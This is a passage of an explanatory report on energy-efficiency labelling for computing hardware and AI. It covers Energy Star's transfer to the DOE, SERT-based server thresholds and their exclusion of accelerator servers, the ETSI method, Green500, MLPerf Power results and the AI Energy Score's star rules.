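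The new agreement replaces one from 2009 and omits its commitments to laboratory testing and regular reviews of the thresholds. Testing may continue anyway, because the EPA also required it in the partnership agreements that manufacturers sign, and those pass to the DOE. But the DOE, as the new lead agency, will have more freedom to change the rules. The 2009 agreement also gave the EPA sole responsibility for setting thresholds. Before that, the DOE had set them for some appliances, including the dishwasher specification that 87% of models could meet.

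The EPA and DOE published a transition plan on 28 August 2026 that covers the transfer of staff knowledge, legal rights and data systems. EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026) gives July 2027 as the completion date. The DOE will also inherit agreements with foreign partners, including Canada, Japan and Switzerland, according to ASA's *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026), a trade association article.

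Industry groups have mostly welcomed the plan, which commits the DOE to recruiting staff for the programme's essential functions. Todd Sims of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association told Utility Dive that the DOE had run a similar voluntary programme for buildings well. He was less sure that it could match the EPA's outreach, which drew on a network of regional offices. Weaker outreach could matter a good deal, because the label's value depends on people recognising it.

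Energy Star's funding has not yet moved to the DOE with the programme. The EPA will transfer whatever remains of the $33 million through an agreement between the agencies. The engineering society ASME reported in *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins* that the House Appropriations Committee had proposed about the same amount for fiscal 2027, again for the EPA. The Senate had not yet released its own bill when the article appeared. If the House version became law, the DOE would run Energy Star with money that Congress had given to the EPA.

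## Energy Star for servers and its treatment of AI systems

Energy Star's closest precedent for rating AI hardware is its label for servers, which usually house AI accelerators. The EPA spent ten years shifting the label's criteria from idle power to useful work, and the label still does not cover most AI machines.

Servers were harder to label than office computers. A desktop can sleep when its user goes home, but a server may receive requests at any hour, and a sleeping server would delay them while it woke up. Owners therefore leave servers on, and many are idle or lightly loaded much of the time. A sleep requirement like the one from 1992 would have saved very little energy.

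A server's efficiency also depends on its job. One machine may be more efficient than another at compressing files but less efficient at holding a large database in memory. The EPA also had to decide which version of a server to test, because buyers can order a single design with hundreds of combinations of processor, memory and disks.

### From idle limits to useful work

The EPA began work on a server specification in February 2007 and released it on 15 May 2009, according to eWeek's *EPA Sanctions Energy Star Specification for Servers* (2009). The agency circulated data on power supplies and idle power alongside the drafts, as it had for desktops. ENERGY STAR's archive lists comments from HP, IBM, Intel, the bank UBS and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric.

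The first version of the Energy Star server specification required efficient power supplies and limited the power that many servers could draw when idle. ServerWatch's *EPA Brings Energy Star Ratings to Servers* reported that about 25% of products would qualify immediately and that a second stage, combining computing performance with energy use, would be ready around October 2010.

That stage needed a benchmark that did not exist. The lack of one had also stopped the EPA from setting a performance requirement for desktops. For servers, the agency worked with the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that writes computer benchmarks and whose members include hardware makers and universities. SPEC released the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT) in 2013. According to the textbook chapter *Benchmarking the Energy Efficiency of Servers*, SPEC built it for government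 programmes by extending a method from one of its earlier benchmarks.

Version 2.0 of the EPA's server specification required makers to submit their SERT results but did not yet set a minimum score. The final draft gave the agency nine months to publish the results anonymously so that it and the industry could evaluate them, according to Mission Critical's *EPA Releases Final Draft Version 2.0 Specification for Computer Servers*. The Green Grid, an industry consortium, then studied whether the data could support thresholds, as its *Analysis of the Server Efficiency Rating Tool* describes. In December 2016, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2016) proposed a way to reduce the results to one number.

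Version 3.0, the first to require a minimum score for servers doing work, took effect on 17 June 2019, nearly nine years later than the EPA had first expected. Version 4.0 took less time. According to ENERGY STAR, the EPA published a discussion guide in March 2022 and the final text in April 2023. The new thresholds took effect on 12 January 2024.

Herrlin (2021), in *Computer Server Selection Guidelines for Energy Efficiency and Decarbonization in Data Centers*, a guide from LBNL, gives the Version 3.0 thresholds for rack servers, the flat machines that slide into a standard data-centre rack. The Version 4.0 thresholds were about 2.0 to 2.4 times as high:

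| Rack server | Version 3.0 minimum score | Version 4.0 minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 11.0 | 26.4 |
| Two processors | 13.0 | 30.4 |
| More than two processors | 16.0 | 31.9 |

Version 4.0 requires makers to measure and report idle power but sets no limit on it. ENERGY STAR also requires larger power supplies of the common single-output type to be 96% efficient at half load, and processors to ship with power-saving features switched on.

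The specification also requires most servers to report their own power draw, the temperature of the air entering them and how busy their processors are. The power reading must generally be accurate to within 5% and update at least every ten seconds. Herrlin notes that operators previously needed costly external meters for this information, and that utilisation data helps them find idle servers to consolidate or retire.

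### How SERT measures a server

SERT runs eleven small test programs, called worklets, and measures the electricity the server uses while running them. All of them run on the server's ordinary processors. ENERGY STAR's *How to Measure Server Efficiency with SERT* sorts them into three groups, which have different weights in the final score:

| Group | Weight | What the worklets do |
|---|---|---|
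| Processor | 65% | Compress data, encrypt it, sort it, compute digital fingerprints of it, solve two kinds of mathematical problem, and process simulated business transactions |
| Memory | 30% | Move data through memory quickly, and make use of a large amount of it |
| Storage | 5% | Read and write data in sequence and in random order |

For each processor worklet, SERT first finds the server's maximum work rate, then repeats the job at fixed fractions of that rate. Most of these worklets run at 100%, 75%, 50% and 25%, while the transaction test uses eight levels. The lower levels matter because real servers are seldom fully busy, and a half-busy server usually draws much more than half its maximum power.

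SERT then normalises the results so that work measured in different units, such as records sorted and blocks of data encrypted, can be compared. It divides the server's rate on each worklet by the rate of a fixed reference machine. A result of 8 means that the server worked eight times as fast as the reference.

The efficiency of each worklet is:

Efficiency = 1,000 × geometric mean of normalised performance ÷ geometric mean of power in watts

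To take the geometric mean of four numbers, multiply them together and take the fourth root. An invented server might produce these results on one worklet:

| Load level | Normalised performance | Power | 1,000 × performance ÷ power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 400 W | 20.0 |
| 75% | 6 | 330 W | 18.2 |
| 50% | 4 | 260 W | 15.4 |
| 25% | 2 | 200 W | 10.0 |
| Geometric mean | 4.43 | 288 W | 15.4 |

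The server would score 20 if SERT tested it only at full load, but its poor efficiency at low loads lowers its score to 15.4. Cutting power by a quarter at any one of the four load levels would raise the score by about 7%. A quarter is 100 watts at full load but only 50 watts at the lowest level, so the method gives makers a strong reason to improve efficiency at low loads.

A full test run takes about two and a half hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *SPEC forms international group to set data center performance standards*. The test method from ENERGY STAR (2023) requires testers to leave the server in the settings it shipped with and not tune it during the run. The power meter sits between the server and its electricity supply, so the measurement includes the server's own fans and power supplies but not the building's cooling.

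### How the weights change the result

SERT takes the geometric mean of the worklet scores within each group and then combines the three group scores:

Final score = processor score^0.65 × memory score^0.30 × storage score^0.05

A 10% improvement in processor efficiency raises the final score by 6.4%. The same improvement in memory raises it by 2.9%, and in storage by 0.5%.

The weights can decide which server earns the label. Suppose two rack servers, each with two processors, get these group scores:

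| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Processor score | 42 | 30 |
| Memory score | 20 | 36 |
| Storage score | 10 | 10 |
| Final score with weights of 65%, 30% and 5% | 31.3 | 30.0 |
| Final score with weights of 50%, 45% and 5% | 28.0 | 30.8 |

The Version 4.0 threshold for these machines is 30.4. With the official weights, Server A passes and Server B fails. If the processor and memory weights were closer together, the results would reverse. The two servers would tie at a processor weight of about 60%, only five percentage points below the official weight.

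Both rankings are valid, because only the weights differ. A company that runs a large database in memory would probably save more electricity with Server B, which does 80% more memory work per joule. The official weights reflect a judgement about what servers typically do, so the label is a better guide for buyers whose work resembles that mix. The problem would be worse for AI servers, since training and inference use the hardware differently.

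Thresholds also vary by server type. A two-processor "resilient" server, which has extra protection against faults, needs a score of only 6.0, about a fifth of the threshold for an ordinary rack server. As with refrigerators and desktops, the label identifies products that are efficient within their category.

Because servers come in many configurations, the specification lets a maker certify a family of servers that share a basic design. The maker tests a low-end, a typical and a high-end version. For a server with two 32-core processors that run two threads per core, the typical version must have at least 256 gigabytes of memory and the high-end one at least 384. All other versions sold under the label must also meet the efficiency threshold, including those that have not been tested.

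### The 38% claim and the buyers

When it published Version 4.0, the EPA (2023) estimated that certified servers would use about 38% less energy on average than standard ones, with power management enabled. It also said that if every server sold in the United States were certified, the savings would grow to more than $4 billion a year, or about 40 TWh of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

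The 38% is a forecast the EPA made nine months before the new thresholds took effect. It depends on operators leaving power management on. The specification requires makers to enable it, but an operator who wants the fastest possible response can switch it off, as IT departments did with sleep mode. The $4 billion figure assumes that every server qualifies, so it is an upper limit on what the label could save.

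SPEC (2025) repeated the claim but described certified servers as "about 38% more energy efficient", which means something different. A server that uses 38% less energy for the same work does 61% more work per joule (1 ÷ 0.62 = 1.61). SPEC also left out the condition about power management.

Federal agencies must buy Energy Star certified servers, according to Herrlin. A server also needs the certification to join the register of EPEAT, a rating for greener electronics. These rules give manufacturers that sell to government a reason to certify. In 2021, buyers could choose from hundreds of certified servers.

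There appears to be no published figure for how many certified servers the large cloud operators buy. Manufacturers must report certified shipments to the EPA every year, but the agency masks the data to protect their confidentiality. Google, Amazon and Meta also design many of their own servers and hire contract manufacturers to build them. These servers may never go on general sale, and the specification covers only products marketed and sold as servers. The companies can measure the servers' efficiency directly and would gain little from a label.

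Some cloud companies do help write the test. Data Center Dynamics lists Google and Microsoft among the members of the SPEC group responsible for SERT. Their membership shows an interest in measuring efficiency, but not that either company uses the label when buying servers.

### Which AI machines the label excludes

Version 4.0 uses the term "auxiliary processing accelerator" for a device that handles work in place of a server's main processor. The definition lists GPUs, reprogrammable chips and data processing units (which take over tasks such as moving network traffic). It does not list Google's TPUs or other custom AI chips, although they fit the general description.

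The specification divides accelerators by whether the customer can remove them. An "expansion" accelerator is a removable card or module. An "integrated" accelerator is one that the customer cannot remove, or without which the server will not run. The rules for AI equipment follow from this division and from how the maker sells the machine:

| Type of machine | Treatment in Version 4.0 |
|---|---|
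| Server sold with or without accelerator cards | Eligible, but testers remove the cards first |
| Server sold only with accelerators | Excluded |
| Server with integrated accelerators | Excluded |
| High-performance computing system, including systems for AI | Excluded |

The specification defines a high-performance computing system as one designed, marketed, sold and optimised for highly parallel work, deep learning or artificial intelligence. It consists of several servers clustered with fast connections, and often contains accelerators. A system assembled from ordinary servers can also fall into this category.

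Most dedicated AI equipment is therefore ineligible for the label. A typical AI server with eight GPUs is a single machine, not a cluster, but it cannot qualify because its maker sells it only with GPUs. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips is ineligible for the same reason and also fits the definition of a high-performance computing system.

The EPA explained the exclusion in a note to the final draft, saying that SERT could not test servers whose accelerators cannot be removed. SERT's worklets do not use accelerators, which still draw power when idle. For example, if a server draws 600 watts at full load without accelerators, four idle GPUs drawing 50 watts each would add 200 watts and cut its measured efficiency at that load by a quarter, even though its processors performed just as well.

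The EPA widened the exclusion for servers with accelerators between the final draft and the final version. The draft excluded these servers only if testers could not run the test with the accelerators removed, so a server always sold with removable GPUs could still have earned the label for the rest of the machine. The final version excludes any server sold only with accelerators. The EPA described this as a small change of scope.

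A certified server can include accelerators if they are optional. Testers remove the cards, and any separate switches connecting them to the processor, before running SERT. The manufacturer must report each card's model and idle power, which testers calculate by subtracting the server's idle power without the card from its idle power with it. Energy Star does not limit this idle power or measure how efficiently the card does its work.

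A buyer could easily misunderstand this label. If the 600-watt server above runs four GPUs that draw 350 watts each when busy, they use 1,400 of the machine's 2,000 watts. The server can carry the Energy Star mark even though the test covered only the parts that use 30% of its electricity.

### SERT 3

SPEC is developing a new version of its tool that would test accelerators. The planned tests in SPEC's *SERT 3 Suite* include machine learning, computer vision, language processing and scientific calculations that stress GPUs. SPEC also plans to cover liquid cooling and direct-current power supplies, both common in AI data centres. The new tests will still measure at several load levels where that makes sense. In July 2026, SPEC still described the tool as under development, and it has not published the weights or the models that the AI tests will run.

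Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, has a seat on the committee that oversees SERT and was already a member when SPEC (2022) announced the committee's formation. Other members include AMD and Intel, which sell competing chips, and Microsoft, which buys such chips in large numbers. Nvidia knows its own chips best, but it also has an interest in tests that suit them. Its rivals have the opposite interest, which offers some protection against biased tests.

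For several years, US trade rules barred SPEC from developing SERT with some of its 12 Chinese member companies because they were on a US government list of restricted firms. SPEC persuaded the Commerce Department to change the rules in late 2022, and in June 2025 it publicly invited the excluded members back. Their participation matters because Chinese, Japanese and European rules also use SERT.

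Energy Star has not committed to labelling AI servers once SERT 3 is ready. Version 4.0 says that the EPA will follow the tool's development and consider whether a future specification can use it. The specification mentions direct-current servers as a possible addition, but not servers with accelerators. In March 2026, when the Department of Energy became the programme's lead agency, Energy Star's page for the specification listed no work on a Version 5.0.

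SPEC released the first SERT in 2013, but makers did not have to reach a minimum score until 2019, which suggests that a label would take time even after its test tool appeared. Accelerators change so quickly that a threshold based on six-year-old test data would probably be useless.

### The ETSI method for servers with accelerators

Europe already has a method for testing servers with their accelerators installed. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2025) published it in April 2025 as standard ES 204 083, which covers "heterogeneous servers", meaning servers that combine ordinary processors with another kind of chip. ETSI developed the standard with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU approved an equivalent version in July 2025, five years after registering the project, with Huawei and Telecom Italia as supporting members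 (ITU, *Energy Efficiency measurement methodology and metrics for heterogeneous servers*, 2025).

The method uses three AI tasks: classifying images, dividing images into regions, and processing language. The server performs each task once as training and once as inference, which makes six worklets. As in SERT, the efficiency of each is its normalised performance divided by power, and a geometric mean combines the three results for training and the three for inference. The final score gives the two groups equal weight:

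Final score = training score^0.5 × inference score^0.5

Equal weights can also give nearly the same score to servers suited to different work. Suppose one server scores 50 on both training and inference, while another scores 30 on training and 90 on inference. Their final scores, calculated as geometric means, are 50 and 52. With the second server, a company that only answers users' requests would do 80% more work per joule, and a company that only trains models would do 40% less. If inference counted for 80% of the score, the second server would score 72 and the first would still score 50.

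ETSI allows comparisons only between servers in the same category. It puts servers with GPUs, reprogrammable chips and custom chips such as TPUs into separate categories, and divides each by the shape of the server. Buyers therefore cannot use the score to choose between a GPU server and a TPU server, which may be the choice that affects energy use most. All the processors in a tested server must also share memory and run under a single operating system, so the method does not measure a training cluster or the network that connects its servers.

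The reported score may be off by up to 10% in either direction. If a regulator later sets a pass mark, a server that falls up to 15% short on a retest would still be accepted, so a pass mark of 30 would allow a retest score of 25.5. Small differences between servers' scores would therefore mean little.

A larger weakness is that ETSI does not say exactly what the server should run. The standard requires "a server EE testing tool" (EE stands for energy efficiency) but names no tool, and it specifies no AI models, batch size or minimum accuracy. Two laboratories could follow it correctly and give the same server very different scores. The standard even describes the training and inference weights as weights for "CPU" and "Memory" worklets, apparently left over from the method for ordinary servers.

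The ETSI standard also sets no pass/fail threshold. It supplies a formula and a measurement procedure that a labelling programme could adopt, but the programme would first have to choose the AI jobs. MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark, already specifies such jobs in detail, while the Green500 ranks whole supercomputers by performance per watt.

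## MLPerf Power and the Green500

Unlike the ETSI standard, two public benchmarks, the Green500 and MLPerf Power, specify the job a machine must run. Supercomputers solve a mathematical problem for the Green500, while MLPerf Power measures the energy a system uses to train or run particular AI models.

### The Green500

The Green500 began in 2007 as a companion to the TOP500, the twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Both lists use High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a large set of linear equations. The TOP500 ranks machines by how many arithmetic operations they complete per second, and the Green500 ranks them by that rate divided by the power they draw, in gigaflops per watt (billions of operations per joule).

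KAIROS, a small machine at the University of Toulouse, led the June 2026 Green500 list with 73.28 gigaflops per watt, according to TOP500 (2026). The same table lists its speed as 3.05 petaflops (million billion operations per second) and its power as 46 kilowatts, which works out to 66 gigaflops per watt. The runner-up, ROMEO-2025, shows a similar gap, probably because operators may submit a separate run tuned for efficiency.

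KAIROS ranked 445th for speed. Efficiency tends to fall slightly as a system grows, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), so the smaller of two machines built from the same parts has an advantage in efficiency. The top three Green500 machines in June shared one design, and KAIROS had about a quarter as many processor cores as ROMEO-2025.

HPL is a poor guide to AI work because it requires 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. AI models usually need only 16 or 8 bits, and chips can do many more of these simpler operations per joule. A related benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets a machine do most of the work in low precision and then refine the answer. This can change which machine ranks higher. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer without GPUs, led the June TOP500 with 2.2 exaflops (billion billion operations per second), about twice the speed of Aurora, an American machine. On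 HPL-MxP, Aurora was faster, with 11.6 exaflops to LineShine's 7.92, IT-Online reported. A ranking by performance per watt would be just as sensitive to the number format as these speed rankings.

A label based on the Green500 could therefore favour chips that are less efficient for AI. The leading machines use Nvidia's GH200, and some of Nvidia's later AI chips have less 64-bit capability. These later chips could score worse on HPL while using far less energy to train a model. Many of the largest commercial AI clusters are not on the list because their owners have no need to enter.

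### How MLPerf Power works

MLPerf is a family of AI benchmarks from MLCommons, a consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates. The benchmarks originally measured only speed. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes how MLCommons added energy measurements. The team behind the paper came from more than 20 organisations, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Meta.

Each MLPerf training test sets a model, a data set and a quality target, and measures how long a system takes to reach the target. One test uses Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The model has already been through its main training, and the test fine-tunes it on a collection of government reports until its error falls to a set level.

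MLPerf inference tests set an accuracy target, such as 99% or 99.9% of the original model's accuracy. Without one, a submitter could save energy by simplifying the model, even if its answers got worse. In the "closed" division all submitters must use the same model, while the "open" division lets them change it.

For inference in data centres, submitters measure the power of the whole system at the wall. A separate computer starts the test and records readings from a power analyser that SPEC has approved. Submitters first do a trial run to find the highest current and voltage, which they use to set the analyser's range for the measured run. The measurement lasts at least 60 seconds, and shorter jobs repeat to fill that time. Efficiency is the number of samples, such as images or questions, processed per second divided by the watts drawn, which gives samples per joule.

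Nobody can attach an analyser to every machine in a cluster of thousands. For training, submitters use telemetry, the readings from power sensors already built into the servers or the equipment that feeds them, and must document how accurate those sensors are. MLPerf's software takes the readings between the logged start and end of the run and adds up the energy:

Energy to train = sum over all servers and network switches of (average power × length of run)

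Submitters who cannot measure the switches' power may estimate it, but they have to explain how they made the estimate. Tschand and colleagues allowed this because some switches provide little data on their own power use, and because cloud companies do not want competitors to learn how their networks are laid out.

MLPerf Power doesn't measure separate storage machines, data preparation or cooling outside the servers, which favours liquid cooling. Suppose two systems each draw 9 kilowatts for identical chips. One uses another kilowatt for fans inside its servers, and the other uses half a kilowatt for pumps elsewhere in the building. MLPerf Power would count 10 kilowatts for the first and 9 for the second, an efficiency gap of 11%, when the real gap is about 5%. The researchers left cooling for future work.

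MLPerf Power deliberately excludes power usage effectiveness (PUE), a measure of data center efficiency, because an efficient building could hide an inefficient machine and reviewers would struggle to verify PUE claims from many different sites. It also does not use the power ratings printed on chips and power supplies, which often greatly overstate what a machine draws in use.

A committee reviews every submission, and MLCommons publishes the accepted ones with their documentation.

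### Gains between generations

MLCommons (2025) counted 1,841 MLPerf Power results by March 2025, covering 60 systems from microcontrollers to clusters. Of these, 590 were for data-centre inference, 792 for smaller "edge" systems that run outside data centres, 447 for tiny embedded devices, and only 12 for training.

The largest data-centre gains were for the language models GPT-J and Llama 2, whose energy efficiency rose more than a hundredfold in about a year. Better chips can explain only a small part of that. When Tschand and colleagues compared successive versions of one chip running the same software, the newest did 1.72 times the work at 0.38 times the power, or about 4.5 times the work per joule. MLCommons had not verified those results. Software improvements on unchanged hardware made 89% of systems more efficient from one round to the next, but only 18% improved by more than half.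 Much of the hundredfold gain probably arose because the first attempts at new tests were inefficient. Progress on edge and tiny systems had levelled off over the latest three rounds.

On BERT, an older language model, raising the test's accuracy target from 99% to 99.9% of the original model's accuracy halved the average data-centre system's efficiency, because 8-bit whole numbers were no longer precise enough and submitters switched to 16-bit numbers. Newer chips can use a more precise 8-bit format and are about 85% as efficient at the higher target as at the lower one. A label would have to specify the accuracy target as well as the model, since an older system could meet the efficiency threshold at 99% but not at 99.9%.

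Classifying an image took 0.0087 joules, while an answer from Llama 2 took 111 joules. The researchers assumed a typical answer of 292 tokens, which gives about 0.38 joules per token.

### Energy and cluster size

The first company to submit power figures for MLPerf training tests was Sustainable Metal Cloud, a Singapore operator. It ran the Llama 2 fine-tuning test on three sizes of cluster built from the same Nvidia H100 GPUs. Firmus' *MLPerf® Training V4.0* gives the verified times and energy totals, from which the average power and GPU time follow:

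| | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs | 512 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the target | 29.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Average power | 6.95 kW | 63.7 kW | 369 kW |
| Energy | 12.1 MJ | 20.6 MJ | 46.6 MJ |
| Energy in kilowatt-hours | 3.4 kWh | 5.7 kWh | 12.9 kWh |
| Total GPU time | 233 minutes | 346 minutes | 1,077 minutes |

One megajoule (MJ) is a million joules. For the two smaller clusters, the arithmetic is:

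8 GPUs: 6.95 kW × 1,746 seconds = 12.1 MJ

64 GPUs: 63.7 kW × 324 seconds = 20.6 MJ

The larger of these clusters had eight times as many GPUs and drew 9.2 times as much power, but finished the job only 5.4 times as fast, so it used 70% more energy (9.2 ÷ 5.4 = 1.7). On 512 GPUs, the job used 3.8 times as much energy as it did on the smallest cluster and took 93% less time.

Firmus also reports energy after conversion to direct current, which is slightly lower, and lists the network separately. By this measure, the 64-GPU run used 8.6 MJ more than the 8-GPU run. Network switches, which the single server did not need for this test, accounted for 5.2 MJ of the increase, and the servers for the other 3.4 MJ. At 512 GPUs, the servers accounted for most of the increase, using 26.5 MJ more than the single server, while the switches used 7.5 MJ. GPUs in a larger cluster spend more time exchanging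 results and waiting for one another. Average power per server fell from 6.7 to 4.7 kilowatts, but total GPU time rose more than fourfold, so the servers used over three times as much energy.

Firmus allocated 16.1 kilowatts of network power to the 64-GPU run because the switches were part of a larger installation. Halving that allocation would lower the run's total energy by 13%, enough to move a cluster across a threshold.

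The increase in energy depends on how large the job is relative to the cluster. Fine-tuning Llama 2 is a small job for 512 GPUs. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system trained DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, almost four times as fast with 1,024 GPUs as with 256, a scaling efficiency of about 97%, according to *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026). Total GPU time rose by only about 3%, so energy would have risen by about the same amount if each GPU drew the same power in both runs. This is an estimate from speed alone, because the article, published on Nvidia's blog, gives no energy figures for training.

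A buyer could not have learned from a label on the H100 whether this fine-tuning job would use 12 MJ or 47 MJ. A label on the whole cluster could show this, but it would also have to include the finishing time or the number of GPUs, or it would favour small, slow clusters. A developer may reasonably pay for extra electricity to get a result in two minutes, especially if engineers would otherwise wait half an hour.

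### Who submits power figures

Reporting power is optional, and few submitters do it. Participation was better in the early inference rounds. In 2021 around 800 results included power data, most of them from one company, Krai, according to AnandTech's *MLPerf Inference v1.0*. When MLPerf first accepted power figures for training, in June 2024, only one of 17 submitters provided them, MLCommons announced. Dell made the only power submission in the next training round. The September 2025 inference round had two, one from Lenovo for data centres and one from GATEOverflow for edge systems, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025).

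Companies are still interested in MLPerf itself. The April 2026 inference round attracted a record 24 organisations (Kanter, 2026, *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*). About 20 organisations, including Microsoft Azure, Dell and Oracle, submitted training results on Nvidia hardware in November 2026. Google published ten results in that round, some on its own Ironwood TPUs and some on Nvidia GPUs (Google, 2026).

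Some important products are missing even from the speed tests. Google did not enter Ironwood in the April inference round, according to taekim's newsletter article *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. AMD did not submit a result for DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced model in the round, but said it intended to submit DeepSeek results in future. Nvidia was the only company with a result on every model.

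Measuring power takes extra equipment and work, and a company that expects a poor result has little reason to publish it. The systems with power figures are therefore probably not typical. The EPA usually sets its threshold at the top quarter of the market, which can't be identified from one or two submissions. Tschand told MLCommons that about ten times as many results would let the team identify more trends and make more specific recommendations.

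### The newest efficiency figures

In 2026 MLCommons introduced a new inference benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, which tests AI services through the same kind of connection that customers' software uses. Its first full results came out in November. They included a test on Kimi K3, a large open model, with tasks such as writing code over many steps. Nvidia compared Vera Rubin with the GB300 system from its previous generation, Blackwell, on the condition that each user receive at least 50 tokens a second:

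| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests handled at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Stated power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Joules per token (power ÷ tokens per second) | 2.4 | 27 |

On these figures Vera Rubin produces 11 times as many tokens per joule, but the comparison has several weaknesses. NVIDIA (2026) gives "provisioned power", the power set aside for the equipment, not measured consumption. MLPerf Power's designers had warned against this kind of substitute. The Vera Rubin result was also still awaiting peer review. The GB300 delivered more speed per user than the test required, so a run closer to 50 tokens a second would probably have handled more requests and narrowed the gap.

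Nvidia's reported gains in throughput per kilowatt also varied by model, ranging between five and ten times across Kimi K3 and two smaller models. Even a large efficiency gap between two chips therefore depends on which model a label's test uses.

### Tuning and ageing

Companies tune their systems for MLPerf, and software can change a score as much as a new chip does. NVIDIA reported that its GB300 system produced 2.7 times as many tokens on DeepSeek-R1 in April 2026 as it had six months earlier, on the same hardware and at the same power. That would cut energy per token by 63%. A GB300 that missed a label's efficiency threshold in the autumn could have met it in the spring, but a buyer who kept the older software would not get the improvement.

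Submitters can also change the hardware's settings. In the 2024 training round, NVIDIA's H100 was 27% faster at 512 GPUs than a year earlier, partly because NVIDIA changed how each chip divided its power. MLPerf Power results may come from settings chosen for speed, settings chosen for efficiency or the defaults, and the published records show which. Energy Star's server test requires testers to leave a machine as it shipped. That rule would be hard to apply to an AI cluster, whose operator normally installs and tunes the software.

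The tests also go out of date quickly. MLCommons' results page for *MLPerf Training* lists 17 tests up to version 5.0, released in 2025, ten of which the consortium had already retired. It replaced two more in November 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025), and added two in June 2026. The April 2026 inference round introduced five new models.

Faster hardware can make a test too short before MLCommons retires it. According to NVIDIA, the Llama 2 test took just over two minutes on 512 GPUs in 2024 and about 24 seconds on 512 newer GPUs in June 2026. The DeepSeek-V3 test took about two minutes on 8,192 GPUs, but it covers only a small part of training such a model, which takes weeks.

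Energy Star left its first performance thresholds for servers unchanged for four and a half years. An AI label revised at that pace would certify chips using models that few companies still ran. Changing the model every year would keep the test relevant, but chips labelled in 2025 and 2026 would have passed different tests, so their labels would not be comparable.

### The case for a common test

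MLPerf's defenders can accept most of these objections and still argue that a common test is better than none. Without one, each company picks its own model, accuracy, batch size and power figure. In the closed division, submitters run the same model to the same target, other participants check their results, and anyone can read the documentation and much of the code. For training, MLPerf repeats each run, discards the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest. The times still vary by roughly 2.5% for image tests and 5% for others, but differences of 2.7 or 11 times are far larger than that.

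There is a good argument for comparing two systems in the same round, on the same model and at a similar size. This does not help with systems whose makers do not submit results, and peer review cannot correct for a cooling system that the rules leave out.

Some of the weaknesses have practical remedies. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, submitters can send in results at any time instead of waiting for the next twice-yearly round, and the benchmark reports a system's performance at many levels of demand, not just one chosen point. Buyers can also ask suppliers for these results when they invite bids. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating language-model inference, recommends that benchmarks publish joules per token alongside accuracy, response time, PUE and utilisation. A buyer could then see whether a low energy figure came from an efficient chip or from slow answers.

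None of this would produce enough power figures while reporting remains optional. Tschand and colleagues suggested certifications or awards for energy efficiency as an incentive. An AI label could follow Energy Star's approach to servers, which was to require measured power with every application and set a threshold only after enough results had come in. Both steps would have to be completed while the benchmark model was still in use.

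## The AI Energy Score

The AI Energy Score is the most direct attempt so far to copy Energy Star for AI. It compares models running on the same machine, whereas MLPerf Power compares machines running the same model. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models online, proposed the score with three colleagues in May 2024. Their Hugging Face article, *Energy Scores for AI Models*, credits the EPA's label as the inspiration.

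*Energy Efficiency Considerations for Popular AI Benchmarks* (2023) had already proposed grading models from A to E on accuracy as well as energy. Luccioni's team rated energy alone. According to *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), the project adapted its method from an earlier study of inference by Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell. In the first tests, the least efficient image classifier used about five times as much energy as the most efficient. For text generation, the ratio was about fifty to one.

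The AI Energy Score launched publicly in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its entry among the summit's initiatives, Paris Peace Forum's *AI Energy Star Ratings* (2025), still used the Energy Star name. Hugging Face's partners were the business-software company Salesforce, the AI developer Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University, and the summit entry also lists Meta. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) gave ratings for 166 models across ten tasks, including text generation, image generation and summarisation. Developers could download a label with one to five stars to display alongside a model.

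### How a model gets its stars

The project compiled 1,000 requests for each task, drawn equally from three existing data sets. The AI Energy Score documentation specifies Nvidia's H100 GPU, which handles the requests one at a time. Software measures the GPU's power use during each run, and the project averages ten runs. The result is given in watt-hours of GPU energy per 1,000 requests, so a figure of 18 means 0.018 watt-hours, or 65 joules, per request.

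The project rates text-generation models in three classes because they differ so much in size. Class A covers models with up to 20 billion parameters, class B up to 66 billion, and class C anything larger. The limits are supposed to correspond to what fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer card, on a single 80-gigabyte H100, or only on several GPUs, but they appear to contain an arithmetic error. The formula in the documentation is two bytes per parameter plus 20% for overhead, so a model with 66 billion parameters needs 158 gigabytes (66 × 2 × 1.2), about twice what an H100 holds. The published limits match the hardware only at one byte per parameter.

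The documentation also describes the star rule in two ways that can give different results. One divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal bands. The other gives five stars to the 20% of models that use the least energy, four stars to the next 20%, and so on. The published stars follow the first rule.

Suppose the project tests five invented models, A to E, which use between 10 and 60 watt-hours. The range is 50, so each band is 10 wide, and any model that uses up to 20 watt-hours gets five stars. Then a sixth model, F, enters at 160 watt-hours. The range becomes 150, each band is 30 wide, and five stars now reach up to 40 watt-hours. Finally, the project splits the six into a small class (A to C) and a large one (D to F), each with its own range:

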